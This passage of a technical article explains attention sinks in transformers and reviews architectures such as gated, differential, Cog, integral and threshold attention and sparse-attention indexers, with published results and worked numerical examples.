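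Fesser and colleagues then intervened on both groups in pretrained vision transformers and measured how much the final representations of the image changed.

| Intervention | No-operation sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the head's average sink value, or one from another image | Little change | Much smaller change than with an ordinary value |
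| Use an ordinary token's value vector | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

For a no-operation sink, the first and last rows together are strong evidence of an off state. The sink contributes nothing the model needs, but the head must be able to attend to it. Otherwise, softmax sends the attention to other tokens, and the head writes when it should not.

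In the second row, replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image did relatively little damage, so most of what these sinks write is the same for every image. A head with a broadcast sink is on, in the sense that it changes the residual stream, but its effect is closer to adding a fixed bias than to passing on information about the image.

These tests used vision transformers, where every token can attend to every other, so a sink can gather information from the whole image before other tokens read from it. In a language model, the first token of a text cannot attend to the tokens after it, so it either adds nothing or adds a vector that depends only on itself. Only a later sink can pass on information about other tokens, which agrees with the division that Zhang and colleagues suggest.

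A negative term that moves a head's attention from a content word to the first token stops the head from copying that word, but it turns the head off only if the first token's value vector is small for that head. If the vector is large, the head produces a fixed output instead. The attention weights would be the same in both cases, so a test of whether a negative term turns a head off should also measure the length of the head's output vector.

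## Models built with gates or explicit subtraction in attention

If ordinary heads attend to the first token because softmax gives them no other way to output almost nothing, heads that can be switched off directly should stop doing so. Heads that can subtract a token's content should also have less need for a separate head like 10.7. Several groups have built such models, mostly to improve performance, and their results also test these predictions. The tests are limited because the researchers trained nearly all of these models from scratch, so the results compare heads that learned under different rules rather than the same head before and after a change.

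### A gate on each head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, let each head scale down what it has read. Write y for the head's weighted average of value vectors, before the model's output matrix, and x for the query token's normalised residual vector. The gated output is

y′ = y ⊙ σ(Gx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

G is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of the gate lies between 0 and 1. When all the entries are close to 0, the head outputs almost nothing, wherever it attends. The gate acts after softmax, so the attention weights stay positive. Alibaba's Qwen team later used this design in its Qwen3-Next models.

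An attention sink acts as a gate of the same form, σ(L − s₁), where s₁ is the first token's score and L combines the scores of all the others. Closing this gate requires a change in the scores of key tokens. The explicit gate closes when Gx, which depends only on the query token, is strongly negative. Earlier components can still contribute negative terms to Gx, but these switch the head off without favouring one key token over another.

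Qiu and colleagues compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for each token. In the table, "largest activation" means the largest value in the residual stream, averaged over layers. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
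| None | – | 0.467 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One value per output entry | 0.116 | 0.048 | 94 | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 0.073 | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gate for all heads | 0.271 | 0.301 | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors instead | 0.221 | 0.297 | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same gate for every input | 0.335 | 0.364 | 471 | 5.917 |
| Cannot fall below 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.451 | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row is the most informative control because its gate adds the same parameters as the one in the second row but can never close. With this gate, the sink stays almost as strong as with no gate, so the ability to close makes the sink unnecessary. That ability accounts for only about half of the improvement in perplexity, because the gate that cannot close achieves the other half. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which makes the head's otherwise linear output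 step more expressive. Extra parameters alone do not explain the result, since adding them elsewhere in the model brought perplexity down to 5.953 at best.

A gate on the value vectors depends on the key token, so it cannot close for one query token and open for another. With this gate, the first token still gets 0.297 of the attention, although the largest activations almost disappear, so sinks can form without the very large entries that produce the sink in GPT-2 small.

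The gated models also performed better after the researchers extended the context length beyond that used in training. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ordinary one 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, before the extension, they scored 79.8 and 79.5, so the sink did little harm at lengths used in training.

These results support the view that ordinary heads use the first token largely to keep their output small. They provide less evidence about negative terms, because Qiu and colleagues did not split the attention scores. A gated head may still rely on negative terms to choose between content tokens. The experiment also does not show which of the mechanisms that Ran-Milo and colleagues discuss produced the ungated model's sink.

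A gate also replaces only one of the functions a sink can have. It lets a head turn off, but it does not help a head that uses its sink to write something. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated the no-operation sinks they could detect but increased the broadcast sinks. Adding a separate pathway for information shared by all tokens then reduced the broadcast sinks, though some remained.

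### Subtracting one set of attention weights from another

*Differential Transformer* (2024) introduced heads that compute two sets of attention weights, each with its own queries and keys, and subtract one from the other. If the two softmaxes give token j the weights aⱼ and bⱼ, its final weight is

wⱼ = aⱼ − λbⱼ

where λ is a learned number. The minus sign acts after softmax. The intention is that both sets contain the same irrelevant attention, which then cancels, as in noise-cancelling headphones.

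Suppose the first set gives 0.40 to the answer, 0.35 to the first token and 0.25 to everything else, while the second gives 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. With λ = 0.6, the final weights are 0.37, −0.01 and 0.04. The first token's final weight is close to zero, although both softmaxes gave it substantial weight. Each softmax still has ordinary negative terms in its scores, but those in the second raise a token's final weight instead of lowering it, because they reduce bⱼ.

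According to the fitted curves, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 11 billion. In a retrieval test with the answer at the end of the context, a differential model placed 0.40 of its attention on the answer and 0.01 on irrelevant text, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 for an ordinary model. The largest attention score before softmax was also lower, at 38.8 instead of 318. This may be because ordinary heads need very large score differences to ignore a token, while differential heads can cancel the attention that remains, but the experiment did not test this.

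A head stays active even when its two sets of weights nearly cancel, because the final weights always sum to 1 − λ and a normalisation step then rescales the head's output to a standard length. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, the differential design needed this step to outperform the ordinary one. Its loss was 3.062 with normalisation and 3.122 without it, compared with 3.087 for the ordinary design. Adding the same step to ordinary heads made almost no difference.

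Kong, Jang and Kwak later questioned the noise-cancelling explanation in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025). They trained their own differential model and compared its two sets of attention weights. The sets were very similar overall but differed more on the 5% of tokens with the most attention, as the explanation predicts. However, except in the lowest layers, the weights after subtraction were close to zero less often than in an ordinary model, and many were clearly negative. On an IOI prompt, for example, the differential model gave the irrelevant subject a negative weight, while an ordinary model gave it a high positive one.

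A differential head can therefore subtract a token's content as well as ignore it. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small also subtracts, but its minus sign is in the OV matrix, so it subtracts nearly every word it attends to. *NDT* (2026) rejects cancellation and hypothesises that the two sets help by specialising in different aspects of the text. If so, adding them could work better than subtracting.

### Keeping the sign of the score

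*More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights* (2024) proposed Cog Attention, which gets negative weights from a single set of scores:

wⱼ = sign(sⱼ) × exp(|sⱼ|) / Σₖ exp(|sₖ|)

The head applies softmax to the absolute value of each score and then restores the sign, so a score that is negative before softmax produces a negative attention weight.

For three tokens with scores of 5, −5 and 0, an ordinary head gives weights of 0.993, 0.000 and 0.007, while a Cog head gives 0.498, −0.498 and 0. The Cog head attends to the second token as strongly as to the first, but subtracts its content. It ignores a token when the score is close to zero, not when it is very negative. Adding the same constant to every score leaves an ordinary head's weights unchanged but can change a Cog head's. Adding 5 here would change the Cog weights to 0.993, 0 and 0.007.

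A strong negative term keeps a token out of an ordinary head's output, but in a Cog head it can give the token a negative weight. The paper argues that this flexibility is useful because an ordinary head's OV matrix is fixed, so the head tends either to copy or to delete whatever it attends to. On the IOI task, the paper contrasts an ordinary head that deletes through its OV matrix with a Cog head that uses negative weights. This argument fits GPT-2 small, where some heads copy names and others subtract them.

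In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) retrained these designs under the same conditions and measured their average accuracy on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each new design replaced ordinary attention in the upper half of the layers.

| Design | 125 million parameters | 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.8 | 47.2 |
| Cog | 40.3 | not tested |
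| Differential | 40.5 | 47.6 |
| Integral | 41.2 | 48.9 |

The gains from subtraction are only 0.4 to 0.7 points. In the smaller models, using Cog or differential attention in every layer reduced the gain to 0.3 and 0.5 points.

The integral design, which did best, averages several sets of scores before a single softmax and never subtracts. Each set uses a fraction of the head's dimensions, and the sum of several short dot products equals one long dot product. The formula for an integral head is therefore that of an ordinary head with smaller initial scores, apart from any difference in how position enters the scores. If such a small change can bring the largest gain, the smaller gains of the other two designs are weak evidence that models need negative weights.

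Kobyzev and colleagues also found that, on the first token, 50% of Cog weights and 41% of differential weights were negative. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, as it is for an idle sink, the sign of its weight barely affects the output, so this doesn't show that subtracting the first token is useful.

### Dropping the rule that weights sum to 1

Differential attention lets weights be negative and also changes what they sum to, so it is hard to tell which change matters. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, built a version in which the two changes are separate steps. They replace softmax with a threshold τ:

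aⱼ = max(0, sⱼ − τ)ᵖ

Here sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the query and the key, and p is at least 1. The model computes a second set of weights in the same way, multiplies it by λ, and subtracts it from the first.

The threshold τ rises with the length of the text because a longer text contains more tokens that match the query by chance. With 64 dimensions and the formula's two adjustable constants set to 1, τ would be 0.38 after 100 tokens and 0.46 after 1,000, so a token with a similarity of 0.42 would count in the shorter text but not the longer one.

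Subtracting τ from every score lets this head turn off. If no token passes the threshold in either set, all the weights are zero and the head writes nothing, without needing an attention sink. The same subtraction would change nothing in an ordinary head, because softmax cancels a constant shared by all scores.

Huang and colleagues report that more than 99% of the weights are exactly zero and that sinks disappear. They attribute sinks in ordinary heads to the rule that weights must sum to 1, which prevents a head from giving every token a weight of zero. They add negative weights for a separate reason, using the second set of weights to cancel chance matches that pass the threshold.

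In *ZeroS*, Lu, Han and colleagues reach a similar off state by subtraction in linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention. They subtract the even share, 1/t for t tokens, from each softmax weight and rescale the remainders, which sum to zero. A head that weights all its tokens equally then outputs zero, whereas an ordinary head would output the average of all the value vectors.

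### Negative votes on which tokens to keep

The designs so far change how a head weights tokens. In sparse attention, a separate component called an indexer first decides which tokens the main heads may read. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.2, two large open models, use an indexer with 64 and 32 small heads respectively. For a given query token, the score of key token i is

sᵢ = Σₕ wₕ max(0, qₕ·kᵢ)

where qₕ is the query of indexer head h, kᵢ is the token's key and wₕ is the head's weight. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. Each head in effect votes on each token. A head with a positive weight can only raise a token's score and one with a negative weight can only lower it, because the dot product counts as zero when it is negative. A slice of an ordinary QK matrix has no such restriction and can raise one token's score while lowering another's.

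The minus sign acts before the main attention starts, and it can exclude a token entirely. The main heads give exactly zero weight to any token the indexer doesn't select, however well it would have matched their queries. But the indexer selects the same number of tokens whatever their scores, so negative terms cannot switch a main head off.

*DOSA* (Meng and Fang, 2026) shows how large the negative terms are, although its aim was to save time. With about a million tokens of input, the indexer accounts for 73% of GLM-5.2's processing time before the first word of output. DoSA computes a quick upper bound on each token's score and skips the full calculation if the bound falls below a cut-off, which is set using the full scores of a sample of tokens.

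Suppose the cut-off is 10, and a token gets +14 from the positive heads and −9 from the negative ones, for a score of 5. An upper bound that ignores the negative heads is still valid, because they can only lower the total. But that bound would be 14, so the token would need full scoring. If a quick calculation guarantees that the negative heads subtract at least 6, the bound drops to 8 and DoSA can reject the token.

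DoSA gets this guarantee by merging the negative heads' weighted queries into one vector, so one dot product replaces many. The merged vote never exceeds the true subtraction, but it can be smaller. If two heads have weighted dot products of 6 and −2, the true subtraction is 6 because the second head counts as zero, but the merged vote is 4. DoSA therefore merges only heads that are active on at least half of the tokens in a sample.

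In GLM-5.2, 2.65% of candidate tokens survived this screening. When Meng and Fang merged all the negative heads instead, including the mostly inactive ones, 4.06% survived. When they left the negative votes out of the bound, 95.06% survived and the indexer took 9.5 times as long.

The jump to 95% shows that the negative heads' contributions are large compared with the distance between a typical token and the cut-off. It does not show that the model would keep different tokens without those heads, because DoSA always makes the final choice with the full scores, so the selection was the same in every version. Even a subtraction that was equal for all tokens could have produced the jump. If the negative heads took 9 from every token's score, the ranking would not change, but a bound without them would be 9 too high against a cut-off that includes them. Testing whether the negative heads also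 change which tokens the model keeps would require deleting them from the full score and comparing the two selections.
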